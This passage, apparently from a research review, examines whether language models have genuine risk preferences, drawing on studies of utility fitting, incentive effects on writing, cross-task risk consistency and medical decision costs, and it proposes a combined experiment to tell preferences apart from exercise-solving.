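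To distinguish those two, an experiment has to include choices the model makes for itself, in the same format as its choices for others. Neither the waiting task nor the single-token task can show whether the recipient matters, because Fish and colleagues always asked on behalf of a user in the waiting task, and none of the three wordings of the single-token task mentioned choosing for someone else.

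### Whether the preference affects other behavior

People who want something will usually do other things to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether the same is true of language models. They first had seven models make many choices between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another, and fit a utility function to each model's choices. The functions predicted held-out choices with an average accuracy of 94.4 percent, so the rankings were very coherent.

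They then used the outcomes as incentives. Each model wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The model was told that a sponsor would fund an outcome if its entry won. In one version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the two entries against each other without seeing the incentive. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could detect the difference.

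| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome vs. dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Appeal for effort vs. no appeal | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer vs. "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome vs. no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The preferred outcome made no detectable difference. It produced no clear improvement in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the appeal for effort clearly improved the writing in 25 of them. So the models had room to write better, and the judges could tell when they tried harder. The models also took the sponsor's promise into account, since they wrote worse when it would fund something harmful.

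A utility function can predict a model's choices in budget-allocation experiments very well and still have no effect on what the model does outside the choice task, so a high CCEI is no better evidence of motivation than an accuracy of 94.4 percent.

But the result doesn't prove that the rankings aren't preferences. A professional translator who would rather support one charity than another may translate equally well for both. The models may also have assumed that no sponsor existed. And effort is an odd measure of attitude to risk, which should affect how a model chooses between risky options, not how well it writes.

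Sun, Min and colleagues (2026) ran a more relevant study, *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*. They gave six models three tasks that have little in common on the surface: flying a drone in uncertain wind, assigning urgency levels to patients, and investing in an unpredictable market. In each task, the model rated how risky the situation was and then picked one of several actions, from cautious to bold. The researchers measured how boldly each model acted for a given risk rating.

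Five of the six models kept the same order from most cautious to boldest in all three tasks. The exception, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. Excluding the one model that doesn't fit is usually suspect, but luck is unlikely to explain the agreement among the other five. If the orders were random, the chance of three matching rankings after dropping any one of the six models would be at most about 1 in 2,400.

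This is the best available evidence that a model's attitude to risk can carry over to tasks that don't resemble economics exercises, but a habit of giving high risk ratings could produce the same result. A model with that habit will seem bold because it takes ordinary actions in situations it has called dangerous. If it has the habit in every task, it will keep its place in the ranking without having any particular attitude to risk. The models' sensitivity to rising risk also varied between tasks, so a curvature measured in one task may not predict choices in another, even when the ranking holds.

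Fish and colleagues report a looser connection, in which developers whose models leaned toward equal pay in the job-assignment task also tended to have models that Americans rated as more favorable to Democrats. This pattern is suggestive at most because it rests on only four developers.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, used medical decisions to compare what models say they are optimizing with what their choices imply. They tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout on four diagnostic problems, including heart disease and infant crying. A model could diagnose the illness, rule it out or defer. In a separate conversation, it estimated the probability that the patient was ill. From the two answers, the researchers could infer how much weight the model gave each kind of mistake.

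Suppose a model treats a missed illness as four times as bad as a false alarm, and a deferral as half as bad as a false alarm. It should rule out the illness when the probability is below 12.5 percent, defer between 12.5 and 50 percent, and diagnose it above 50 percent. If its actual cutoffs differ, its choices imply a different weighting of these outcomes.

The models' decisions were fairly consistent with some set of costs, but all the models struggled to describe those costs accurately or to adopt a different set when the prompt specified one. A solver that writes down a cost function and applies it could report the function and swap in new numbers, so the models don't seem to work that way. They may instead weigh mistakes in a way that is hard for them to put into words or override. But applying a specified cost function also requires combining it with an uncertain diagnosis, which is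 harder than comparing an interest rate with a sum of money. The near-perfect competency scores in *EconEvals* show that models can adopt a stated objective when the task is simple enough.

A researcher could easily run a similar check in a budget-allocation task by asking the model in a separate conversation which utility function it would use, then comparing the answer with the function that fits its splits. If the model answers "log utility" but splits its points in proportion to the rates, its stated function isn't guiding its choices.

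### A combined experiment

A single experiment could make all these comparisons on one reasoning model. It would use the two-account task, but account A would pay out with probability ⅔. Log utility would then put 67 points in A, so the researcher could distinguish it from an equal split. The model would play 25 rounds in each of 40 conversations, and the researcher would fit a utility function to each conversation. That would show whether the model uses the same function every time or changes its objective between runs, as Claude 4.1 Opus does in the job-assignment task.

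The researcher would then vary three features in every combination:

- **Reasoning:** on, or as close to off as the model allows.
- **Appearance:** the usual points and exchange rates, or an ordinary job in which the model handles a small firm's email and has to divide $100 between two suppliers, with the same odds and returns.
- **Recipient:** the model's own budget for later work, an unnamed user, or a user who has said that losing most of the money would be a disaster.

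This makes 12 versions and 12,000 allocations. A specified version of each would tell the model to maximize the expected payoff, to check that it can solve the problem. When reasoning is on, coders would record any function the model names, and the trace-editing test would check whether that function determines the split. The money should be real where possible, so that the model's own budget grows or shrinks.

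Finally, the model would choose between a sure sum and an even chance of $80 or $20. That gamble is worth $40 to someone with log utility, $45 with square-root utility and $50 to someone who maximizes the expected payoff. Before seeing these choices, the researcher would use the model's budget splits to predict how large the sure sum must be for the model to take it over the gamble.

| Change | Preference about payoffs | Textbook exercise | Preference for answering well |
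|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | Same attitude to risk | No reason to match the written function | Same only if the model can guess the good answer quickly |
| Ordinary job instead of points and rates | Same function | A different function, or none | Changes if the job suggests that the asker wants something else |
| User who fears losses | More cautious for that user, unchanged for its own budget | Same function for everyone | More cautious for that user |
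| Sure sum or gamble | Switches near the predicted sum | No reason to switch there | Depends on what the asker seems to want |

The strongest evidence for a preference would be a model that names log utility in the budget task, puts about 67 percent of the money with the likelier supplier in the email job, does much the same with reasoning off, and switches to the sure sum at about $40. If log utility appeared only alongside points and exchange rates, it would be much more plausible that the model was solving an exercise. If the function changed with cues about the asker, and the model showed no steady attitude when the money was for its own budget, the best explanation would be a preference for answering well.

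A model could also pass every test because it had learned to use log utility everywhere as a convention. No set of choices can completely rule this out, but two comparison models would show how well the experiment works. The first, fine-tuned to have a known attitude to risk, ought to pass. The second, an ordinary model told to assume log utility for the budget problem only, ought to fail because it is solving an exercise. If its later choices between sure sums and gambles also switched at $40, the experiment couldn't tell a preference from an exercise.
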